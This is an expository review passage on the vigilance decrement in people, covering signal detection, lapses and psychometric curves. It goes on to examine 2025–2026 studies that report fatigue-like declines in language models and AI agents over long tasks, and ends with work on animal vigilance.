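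In 2016, Bastien Blain, Guillaume Hollard and Mathias Pessiglione tested the effects of a full working day. Their volunteers spent more than six hours on hard memory and task-switching exercises, on easy versions of them, or at leisure. At intervals they chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Only the hard-exercise group increasingly chose the smaller sum as the day went on. Brain scans showed reduced activity in a region of the frontal cortex that both the exercises and the choices had engaged.

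The comparison with the easy exercises makes this some of the better evidence for carry-over, since time awake, hunger and the laboratory setting were much the same for everyone. But choosing the smaller sum, unlike missing a signal, is not a mistake. A tired person who takes the money now may just be less willing to wait. The experiment therefore shows that long mental work can change what people want from a different task, but it is little evidence of whether they could still do it.

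## Lapses, rare false alarms and the reanalysis of the decrement, 2016 to 2026

Rewards and second tasks help to show whether tired people have lost ability or only willingness. In tasks that involve watching for rare signals, researchers had relied on sensitivity (d′) to answer much the same question, and the 1995 meta-analysis seemed to show that sensitivity usually fell over time. In 2016 the psychologists David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of this evidence came from an error in how sensitivity was measured.

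A stricter criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity when people make very few false alarms. Researchers recognise a stricter criterion by a fall in both hits and false alarms. But modern laboratory vigilance tasks are often short and easy, so many people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they become stricter, their hits fall while their false alarms can hardly fall any further, so their calculated sensitivity, d′, drops.

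### A worked example

Suppose each block of a watch contains 20 signals and 180 non-signals. A watcher catches 18 signals and makes one false alarm in the first block, then catches 14 signals and makes no false alarms in the last block. The formula for d′ gives infinity when the false-alarm rate is zero, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| | First block | Last block |
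|---|---|---|
| Adjusted hit rate | 18.5 ÷ 21 = 88% | 14.5 ÷ 21 = 69% |
| Adjusted false-alarm rate | 1.5 ÷ 181 = 0.83% | 0.5 ÷ 181 = 0.28% |
| Estimated d′ | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Estimated c | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The watcher seems to have become stricter, but the adjustment for zero false alarms accounts for the whole apparent loss of sensitivity. If only the criterion had moved, d′ would still be 3.6, and a hit rate of 69% would go with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, watchers would make an average of 0.2 false alarms in 180 non-signals, and about five in six would make none. The adjustment changes their rate from zero to 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate, which lowers the calculated d′.

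A real loss of sensitivity could produce the same counts. If the cutoff had stayed the same while the signals became harder to see, d′ would have fallen to 2.9 and the watcher would make 1.5 false alarms on average, but more than one such watcher in five would still make none by chance. One block therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Averaging many people's d′ scores doesn't solve the problem, because the adjustment shifts most of them in the same direction. Adding up the raw counts works better, because a hundred watchers would make about 150 false alarms in total if sensitivity had fallen and about 19 if only the cutoff had moved.

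Many researchers instead use A′, which needs no adjustment. In this example it does worse, falling from 0.97 to 0.92 when only the criterion changes. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, at every level of true sensitivity. Helton and Russell used A′ in their experiments on breaks, so part of the fall they found in people who watched without a break could reflect a stricter criterion.

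### The lure experiment and the reply

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by giving people more opportunities for false alarms. Volunteers worked online for about 12 minutes, watching words appear one at a time and responding to any four-legged animal. Each of the five blocks had 100 words, ten of them signals such as "llama" or "squirrel". The other 90 were everyday nouns such as "apple", except that for one group ten of these were replaced by lures, animals without four legs such as "canary" or "lobster".

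People reported fewer signals as time went on, and sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted all false alarms together. The researchers then compared signals with lures alone, which were as common as signals and which people often reported by mistake. On this comparison, people still became stricter about reporting signals, but they did not become worse at telling signals from lures. Thomson and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks was extremely weak.

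In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues objected in reply in 2017 that the lure task contains three kinds of word instead of two, so a watcher might use one cutoff to separate ordinary nouns from lures and another to separate lures from signals. Signal detection theory usually assumes a single cutoff. They also suggested that reading 80 ordinary words in each block would drain the resources people need to tell signals from lures. This objection is weak because people did not get worse at telling signals from lures, as they should have if those resources were drained.

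They also pointed out that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion as well as sensitivity. This is correct, but it doesn't help their case much. In the worked example, a pure change of criterion would raise c to 1.3, but the estimate is only 1.1. At least here, the shortage of false alarms makes the change in criterion look smaller than it was.

Fraulini and colleagues' doubts about the setting were more reasonable. Most vigilance experiments last from half an hour to several hours, and nobody knew where the online volunteers were or what else they were doing. Fraulini's team accepted that Thomson's team had identified a real limitation, but thought it premature to reject the idea of sensitivity losses, given the size of the older literature.

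The same five researchers then ran the experiment in a laboratory. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), 130 students did the word task in private cubicles, without phones or watches. Over time, people again became stricter and reported fewer lures. Their sensitivity rose, whether measured by d′, by A′ or from the lures alone. This supports Thomson's team on the main point, and it is more convincing because it comes from critics. Claypoole and colleagues still warn against generalising from tasks with lures, because the lures also made people catch fewer real signals.

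*The vigilance decrement* cites a 2021 study by Luna and colleagues as further support. In their attention test, sensitivity fell only among people whose false alarms were already close to zero, not among those who began with a fairly high rate. This is the pattern one would expect if the loss came from the measurement.

### How lapses imitate other changes

Lapses can mislead researchers in a similar way. Suppose a watcher has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and a criterion (c) of 0.5, and so catches 77% of signals and makes false alarms to 4% of non-signals. Later he takes in nothing during a fifth of the events but attends to the rest as well as before. He now catches 62% of signals and makes false alarms to 3.2% of non-signals. The usual formulas give a d′ of 2.15 and a c of 0.8, so he seems to have become less sensitive and stricter, although his sensitivity and criterion are unchanged when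 he is attending.

Researchers cannot correct this with ordinary yes-or-no data. Gyles and colleagues explain that such data provide only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while a model that includes lapses has four unknowns: the watcher's sensitivity, the cutoff, how often he lapses, and how often he presses the key during a lapse.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani solved this problem in 2021 by varying the strength of the events. People judged events that ranged from clearly below the limit for a signal to clearly above it, instead of one kind of signal and one kind of non-signal. Plotting the share of "yes" responses at each strength gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve, and each kind of change alters its shape differently.

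The table shows this for an invented watcher. At first his cutoff is a strength of 2, and his impressions vary around the true strength with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of events reported | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter cutoff (2.5) | 7% | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| Lower sensitivity (standard deviation 1.5) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
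| Lapses on a tenth of events | 14% | 45% | 76% | 90% |

A stricter cutoff moves the curve to the right, and lower sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses lower its top, because even a very strict watcher will report an unmistakable signal if he is attending to it. Lower sensitivity and more lapses would look almost the same at a strength of 3 alone, but their effects differ at the strongest signals.

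*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* reports the first results of the method. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual watch by 99 young adults and found evidence that people became stricter about reporting a signal, lost some sensitivity and lapsed more often. A real loss of sensitivity was therefore possible, although Gyles and colleagues later noted that such losses only slightly reduce the number of signals people catch.

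### Replications without the loss of sensitivity

The loss of sensitivity has been hard to replicate. In 2021 the same laboratories ran an online version with 129 people (*A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*). They found very strong evidence that lapses increased and strong evidence that people became stricter, but hardly any evidence of lower sensitivity.

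In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had taken the attention test used by Luna and colleagues. Participants mostly reported which way an arrow pointed, but had to press a different key when it was slightly higher or lower than usual. Analyses using A′ had shown a clear loss of sensitivity over time on this test. The analysis with psychometric curves found no such loss, but lapses increased and the criterion became stricter.

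Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's volunteers lost sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, and their memory of it became less accurate as they worked. This agrees with Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity falls when people compare rapid events with a remembered one. The arrow test may have relied less on memory because people could use other arrows in the display as a reference.

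Later evidence counts against this explanation. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment in which 356 people watched pairs of small marks and reported those that were further apart than a set distance, presumably judged from memory. The pairs appeared 40 times a minute amid moving visual noise, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People became stricter about what they reported and lapsed more, but the evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and traced the apparent loss to a badly specified model.

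Other results from the McCarley and Yamani laboratories are similar. Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, does not list sensitivity among the changes found in an online vigilance task. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, set their analysis plan in advance and found that stricter criteria and lapses accounted for most of the decline.

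### When the changes cancel out

Gyles and colleagues adapted the method to a task that did not depend on seeing faint signals. Volunteers played a security officer watching a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and pressed a key if the readings together suggested an attack. Normal readings averaged 490 and attack readings 510, but they varied so much that no single number was conclusive. One set of readings in five represented an attack, and the task lasted 12 minutes.

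The researchers assumed that people compare their estimate of the average reading with a cutoff when they are attending, and guess when they are not:

chance of a key press = (1 − lapse rate) × Φ((average reading − cutoff) ÷ noise) + lapse rate × guess rate

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in the signal detection formulas, and noise is the typical error in a person's estimate of the average. The guess rate is the chance of pressing the key during a lapse.

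| | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | 5% | 7% |
| Guess rate | 70% | 56% |
| Noise (points) | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Cutoff, compared with 500 | 1.4 below | 1.4 below |

People lapsed more and pressed the key less often when they lapsed, but they also got better at estimating the average, probably through practice. For a reading ten points above the cutoff, the formula gives about an 87% chance of a key press in both periods. The hit rate therefore barely changed in the 180 people analysed, and looking at it alone would have missed these changes.

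Kraepelin met the same problem with adding, where practice could hide fatigue, but the model separates the two without a rest break. It assumes that people attend either fully or not at all. If attention fades by degrees, some of the change that the researchers attribute to lapses may come from something else.

### Judging every event

Henri Skinner and Barry Giesbrecht recommended dealing with rare false alarms by using a task in which pictures follow each other without a gap and a few stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. People begin to miss the longer pictures within about three minutes, so an experimenter can bring on the decline several times in one session and collect more data. False alarms are still rare in the standard version, so Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed using rewards, instructions or more frequent targets to make people readier to respond.

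Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, made targets more common. Fifty-six people watched pictures, most of which lasted 800 milliseconds, and pressed a key when one lasted 1,200. The longer pictures made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the total. Over time, people caught fewer of them and became stricter about responding, and their measured sensitivity fell. Even at 20%, most people may have made too few false alarms to rule out an error like the one in the worked example.

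The following year, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge every picture as short or long, so that a judgement of "short" could be distinguished from a failure to respond because of a lapse. Over time, hits and false alarms both fell, c rose, and d′ did not reliably change. Omissions also became more frequent, but Skinner and colleagues concluded that they did not cause the shift in criterion.

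Their conclusion is well supported for the long pictures, because people increasingly called them short, and a failure to respond cannot explain that. It is less clear for the short pictures, where the share correctly called short stayed level while the share wrongly called long fell, so omissions must have made up much of the difference.

The two experiments also differed in pace, with about 70 new pictures a minute in 2025 and about 36 in 2026. If fast events reduce sensitivity, as Parasuraman found, the slower pace could explain why d′ held steady in 2026. Running the 2026 version at the 2025 pace would show whether the pace or the way of responding made the difference.

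### Mind wandering during a watch

Psychometric curves show how often people lapse but not why. A person may be thinking about something else, looking away or briefly asleep. Researchers therefore interrupt people at irregular moments and ask what they were attending to. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) combined 68 research reports, containing almost half a million answers from over 10,000 people, and confirmed that minds wander more often as a task goes on.

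Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tested whether people whose minds wander more as a task goes on also perform worse as it goes on. In an online task, 310 students spent ten minutes pressing a key for every digit except 3. Fifteen times they rated their attention from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). Their average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, their accuracy (A′) fell from 0.82 to 0.77, and their response times became more uneven. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48.

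The link is moderate and doesn't show that mind wandering caused the errors. A student who notices several mistakes may rate his attention lower because of them. Schwartzman and colleagues measured accuracy with A′ and found the same pattern with d′ and with the share of correct responses to the 3s. Students who said they were motivated reported a smaller rise in mind wandering, but they rated their motivation after finishing and may have been judging how the task had gone. Motivation did not reliably reduce the fall in A′.

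Mind wandering is also far more common than lapses in the strict sense. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs*, people doing the PVT reported mind wandering at about two-thirds of the interruptions, and it was more often unintentional than deliberate. Gyles and colleagues, using a different task, found a lapse rate of 5% to 7%. People can evidently think of other things and still respond to what is on the screen, at least in easy tasks. In Chen and colleagues' study, breaks kept accuracy up but did not stop mind wandering from increasing. Mind wandering is probably one source of lapses, but a poor measure of how many occur.

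### Which changes are best established

The recent experiments that measured these changes separately gave the following results.

| Experiment | Criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani, 99 people | Stricter | Fell | Rose |
| Their laboratories' online version, 129 people | Stricter | Little evidence of a fall | Rose |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues, 553 people | Stricter | No change | Rose |
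| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people | Stricter | No change | Rose |
| Gyles and colleagues, network task, 180 people | No change | Improved | Rose |
| Skinner and colleagues (2025), 56 people | Stricter | Fell | Not separated |
| Skinner and colleagues (2026) | Stricter | No change | Omissions rose |

The stricter criterion is the best-established change. Researchers have found it since 1963 with ratings, yes-or-no answers and psychometric curves, and Gyles and colleagues attribute most of the fall in detections to it. Recent studies find an increase in lapses just as consistently, but most of that evidence comes from short online tasks and from a few laboratories that use similar models. In several of these tasks a fifth of the events were signals, compared with about one in 150 on Mackworth's clock.

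Sensitivity varies with the task, and the older evidence that it falls is mixed in quality. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice test avoided the problem of rare false alarms, but lapses would also have lowered its scores. Parasuraman's listeners rated every sound, so rare false alarms are a less likely explanation. Lapses alone also do not easily explain why only the group that compared rapid tones with a remembered one got worse. *The vigilance decrement* is therefore right that rejecting every loss of sensitivity would go too far. A loss seems most likely when events come quickly and people have to remember a standard, but even then it often does not appear.

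These findings also affect how much of the decline should be called fatigue. A stricter criterion may reflect only learning. More frequent lapses, like Bills's blocks, look more like fatigue, but boredom can also cause them. Researchers could fit psychometric curves before and after a break to see whether rest makes lapses rarer, relaxes the criterion, or does both.

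## Studies that report fatigue-like decline in language models, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several research groups have reported that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do worse as a task gets longer. One group calls this decline "cognitive fatigue". Like Kraepelin's school, these researchers start from a decline in performance, which can have many causes besides fatigue.

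A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context is the text someone has given it plus everything it has written so far. The model uses the context to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and they stay the same while it writes an answer, so only the context changes.

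### Errors that add up

If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each item in a list wrong, its chance of a flawless run is 0.99^50, or 61%, for 50 items and 0.99^100, or 37%, for 100. The share of flawless runs would fall steeply as lists got longer, even though the model's accuracy on each item stayed the same. Anyone who claims that a model tires has to rule out this explanation first.

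*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, if p is the chance of getting one item right, a share s of runs will still be flawless after about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) items. Half of all runs contain a mistake by item 69 at 99% accuracy per item, and by item 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain per item makes much longer runs possible.

The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure at the next step, given none so far. In the example it stays at 1% throughout, whereas a worker who was tiring would have a rising hazard. Statisticians often describe such changes with the Weibull curve, which gives the chance of getting through a task of length t as

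success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and the exponent k determines how the hazard changes with length. Doubling the length multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so the hazard rises when k is above 1, stays constant when k is 1, and falls when k is below 1. The table compares four workers who all succeed half the time on one-hour tasks.

| k | Hazard | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks |
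|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Falls | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.6 | Falls | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | Constant | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5 | Rises | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |

### Ord's half-life and its revision

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this reasoning to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task by how long it takes a person. Success rates fell with task length roughly as a constant hazard predicts, so each agent seemed to have a half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant hazard would have put the second figure at 19 minutes, a difference within the margin of error.

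Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4% success. Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip and understates the gap. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

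In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Read literally, this means that both agents and people become less likely to fail at any given moment the longer they have been working, and that the decline is steeper for people. The exact shape of the curve remains uncertain, since a different formula fits the data slightly better and gives an estimate twenty times longer for the length of tasks that agents can do 99% of the time.

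### Why tasks of different lengths cannot reveal fatigue

People tire over hours of work, yet by the same method their hazard falls most steeply. The long tasks in METR's collection are separate tasks rather than continuations of the short ones, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy runs are still going but only 12% of the hard ones, so the average among the remaining runs has dropped to 2.2%. If the worker then tires and both chances double, the average rises to 4.3%. The measured hazard is still lower than at the start, even though the worker is now twice as likely to fail at each step of either kind of task.

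Ord described this mixing effect in a 2025 footnote but did not return to it when he changed his mind. Another problem is that METR measured task length by how long people took, so if people slow down on long tasks, the measurement already includes some of their fatigue.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the kind of curve METR usually finds can come from tasks with constant hazards of different sizes or from tasks whose hazard rises. Better data of the same kind would not help tell these explanations apart, but running each agent on the same task several times does, because it shows how much tasks differ in difficulty.

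Zhao compared the chance of succeeding twice on a task with the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the hazard (the rate of failure at each point in a run) stays constant, the two are equally likely. If it rises during a run, two short successes are more likely, because the hazard resets at the start of the second run but keeps rising through the long one. Zhao could make this comparison because METR had run its agents on most tasks more than once.

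No model's results pointed clearly to a falling hazard. In METR's first data release, results for all five of the strongest models, among them o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leaned toward a rising hazard. In the second release, results for nine of ten strong models did so, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated. The method also assumes that long tasks are as varied in difficulty as short ones. Even a reliable k above 1 might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Exam researchers solved a similar problem by giving pupils the same question early or late in a test.

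### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, did not count failures at all. They defined fatigue by what happens inside the model while it writes, and combined three measurements in a Fatigue Index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A measures lost attention to the prompt, the text that the user supplied. When a model calculates a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. A is 1 minus the total weight on the beginning of the prompt (at most 64 tokens). E depends on entropy, which is low when one token is almost certain to come next and high when many tokens are about equally likely. E is zero while entropy is between 3.8 and 5.0 and grows as entropy moves outside that range. D is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the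 end of the prompt, as a share of a fixed maximum.

The researchers chose the weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 based on their view of what matters most. They compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including TinyLlama, BLOOM-3B, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat, but most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model that Meta released in 2022. It wrote 27,405 answers to questions from three standard collections. Each answer was limited to 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words.

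The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then more slowly towards a ceiling of about 0.94. Marwah and colleagues compared it with how much each answer repeated itself. They report a correlation of 0.94 in the abstract but 0.82 to 0.86 for the three collections in their table. Over the first 20 tokens the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index is much better at recognising repetition than at predicting it.

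Part of the remaining correlation is built in, because a model that is repeating itself can easily predict the next token, and the resulting low entropy raises the index. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this. On one collection, they also measured how well each part of the index identified the most repetitive answers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The full index scored 0.98, and entropy alone scored 0.95. Lost attention alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, because attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the most repetitive answers. They still gave lost attention the largest weight in the formula because they think attention to the prompt reflects whether a model is following its instructions, which the repetition test did not measure.

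The entropy band also raises doubt, because all nine models in the comparison had an average entropy below 3.8 and so counted as unhealthy on average. A is also likely to grow in any long text, because each new token takes a share of an attention total that cannot exceed 1, so a model's index could rise even while it was writing well.

Marwah and colleagues call "cognitive fatigue" an "intentional analogy chosen for interpretability" and warn readers not to take it as a claim about thought or experience. They still use the term loosely in places. For example, they called Llama-2-13B-Chat's repeated stock refusals "safety fatigue", although a model can refuse in its first sentence.

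*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration tool that some of the same researchers built. The tool displays the index while a model writes and offers four interventions when the index gets too high.

- Put the original prompt back at the front of the context when attention to it falls.
- Rebuild the context from the prompt and the most recent text every 50 tokens.
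- Make the choice of the next token more or less random to keep entropy near a target.
- Pause every 30 tokens for a one-line reminder of the task.

The published test used Falcon-7B-Instruct and a single question. The index was 0.36 without intervention and between 0.31 and 0.34 with one. One question is too few to compare the methods, and the test did not measure whether the answers improved. Steering entropy lowers the index almost by definition, since entropy is part of the formula. The rebuilt context kept the last 128 tokens, but answers were limited to 120, so the context always included everything the model had written. Testing a fresh start would require much longer answers.

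### Repeating one operation

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, came closer to the design Zhao asks for by giving models the same operation at many lengths. The three tasks were to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, to add two long numbers, and to multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The researchers tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without calculators or other tools, and counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

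If each position had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall gradually, as in the 1% example. It did not on any of the 19 curves. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a certain length and then dropped much faster than a constant error rate allows. Hou and colleagues call this the accuracy cliff. The length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344 positions, depending on the model and the task. They describe the curves with the formula

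share of flawless answers = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1))

where N is the length, b is the error rate for a single step and a is the factor by which errors accumulate. With b at 0.1% and a at 1.01, for example, 77% of answers with 100 positions and 23% of answers with 200 would be flawless. A constant error rate of 0.1% would give 90% and 82%.

This is good evidence that errors become more frequent as the answer gets longer, but the formula does not show where in the answer they occur. The model may start well and then get worse, as a tiring person does, or it may handle a long string less accurately from the first letter. Each prompt contained ten problems of the same length, so comparing the first answer with the tenth would be a more direct test of decline within a reply.

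Hou and colleagues also split the quantum task into parts and gave the models each part separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cliff moved from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little on the strict scoring because it made mistakes when it put the parts back together. Splitting the work helped the stronger model much as breaks help people, but it gave the model a shorter problem as well as a fresh start, so the gain may not come from the fresh start alone.

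### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured accuracy at each step of 10,664 runs by nine models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude-3-Haiku. The models updated account balances, tracked a changing variable, edited a string of text, or followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as a sign that the hazard rises during a run.

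In these tasks, however, a wrong step can make the later ones wrong. A model that enters one payment incorrectly will report a wrong balance from then on, even if it handles every later payment correctly. Mittal found that runs rarely recovered after an error. Suppose a model has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and never recovers. Its average accuracy would be about 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. A constant chance of a first error can therefore produce a larger drop than the one Mittal reported.

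The curves fitted to whole tasks also support a constant hazard in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects success rates of 42% for eight-step tasks and 24% for hundred-step tasks. But a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give a success rate of only about 2% over eight steps. The projection presumably averages over combinations, some of them nearly perfect, and so mixes easy and hard cases, as METR's curve does.

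Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all at once. Shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, so a long context was probably not the main cause of failure. But the shortened history left out some of the model's earlier work, which could explain why it did worse.

Sinha and colleagues scored each step on its own so that earlier errors would not count against later steps. In their task, a model looked up one number per turn and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

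To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers changed the models' earlier answers in the history. When they replaced those answers with correct ones, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had close to perfect accuracy even at turn 100. When they inserted errors, accuracy dropped, and it dropped further with more errors. The models seemed to continue the pattern of mistakes in the history. Small models lost some accuracy even with a correct history, so the length of the history also had an effect of its own.

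The errors in the history did not affect versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before each answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that earlier errors and answer length separately caused later errors in more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used tasks with one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, and changed parts of the answer while the model was writing it. When 15% of the earlier part was wrong, only about half of what followed was right. The loss of accuracy from length was limited.

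### Tests with equal and independent items

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had the model copy a text of random words and replace certain words according to a list of rules. The replacements were designed to be equally simple and independent of each other. Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules before the share of correct replacements dropped to 95%. Kutomanov's second measure, "fatigue capacity", concerns the length of the text instead of the number of rules.

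The scoring counted every later replacement as wrong once the copy lost its structure, for instance because the model had begun repeating lines, so a single loss of place could look like a lasting decline. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and separately scored losing one's place, applying a rule wrongly and changing a word that no rule covers. The paper also dropped the 95% level, because capacities at that level depended on the load used to calculate them. The models ranked differently by fatigue capacity than by the number of rules they could follow, which suggests that handling long texts and handling many instructions are partly separate abilities.

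Length does not always harm performance. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open-weight models followed chains of logical steps containing no distractions. Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps. Only some of the reasoning models did worse at 128, including a small DeepSeek model that fell to 70% (uncertainty range 48% to 86%). Many models were still perfect at the longest chain, so the test cannot show where they would begin to fail.

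When stronger models fail, they often fail suddenly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tracked documents through 20 rounds of editing by models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6. Between 80% and 98% of the total damage came from individual rounds in which a document lost at least ten points of its score. Stronger models made such errors later and less often. Averaged over many documents, these sudden losses look like a gradual decline because they happen at different rounds.

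A failure can also appear long after its cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark the first harmful error in each. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was two-thirds of the run. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot give a hazard rate, but it is a reason not to treat the point of collapse as the point at which an agent began to do worse.

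In the test with the newest models, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), 205 models were given a row of identical items and asked how many there were. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly, apart from a few slips, up to 317 items, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. The median model reached 50 and the best 627. Each model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths beyond its limit. Dai and Fan also compared 77 pairs in which the same model ran with and without reasoning. Reasoning used 224 times as many tokens but did not raise the limit in the median pair.

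The collapse looks like Hou and colleagues' cliff, and it recurred at nearly the same length when Dai and Fan repeated the last part of the scan. But counting is a single judgement about the whole row, so a longer row makes the question harder as well as adding work. The separators also mattered, as one strong model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

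## What a machine would have to show to count as fatigued

Psychologists applied ideas from human watch-keeping to animals before anyone applied them to language models. Animals cannot rate their own tiredness, so experimenters had to work out from behaviour alone whether a decline in performance came from hunger, dulled senses or something more like fatigue. Their controls are a useful guide to testing machines for fatigue.

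### Spiders, rodents and dolphins

As a graduate student, William Helton, who later ran the experiments with Russell on breaks, read that dogs trained to find explosives need a rest after 45 to 60 minutes of searching. According to *The vigilance decrement*, this reminded him of people on a long watch, but it is unclear whether anyone has confirmed the similarity.

The evidence is better for jumping spiders, which rely heavily on sight and turn to face things that move. Melrose and colleagues reported in *Vigilance all the way down* (2019) that the spiders detected fewer signals as a session went on. Over three periods of about four minutes each, their detection rate fell from about 57% to 40%, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%.

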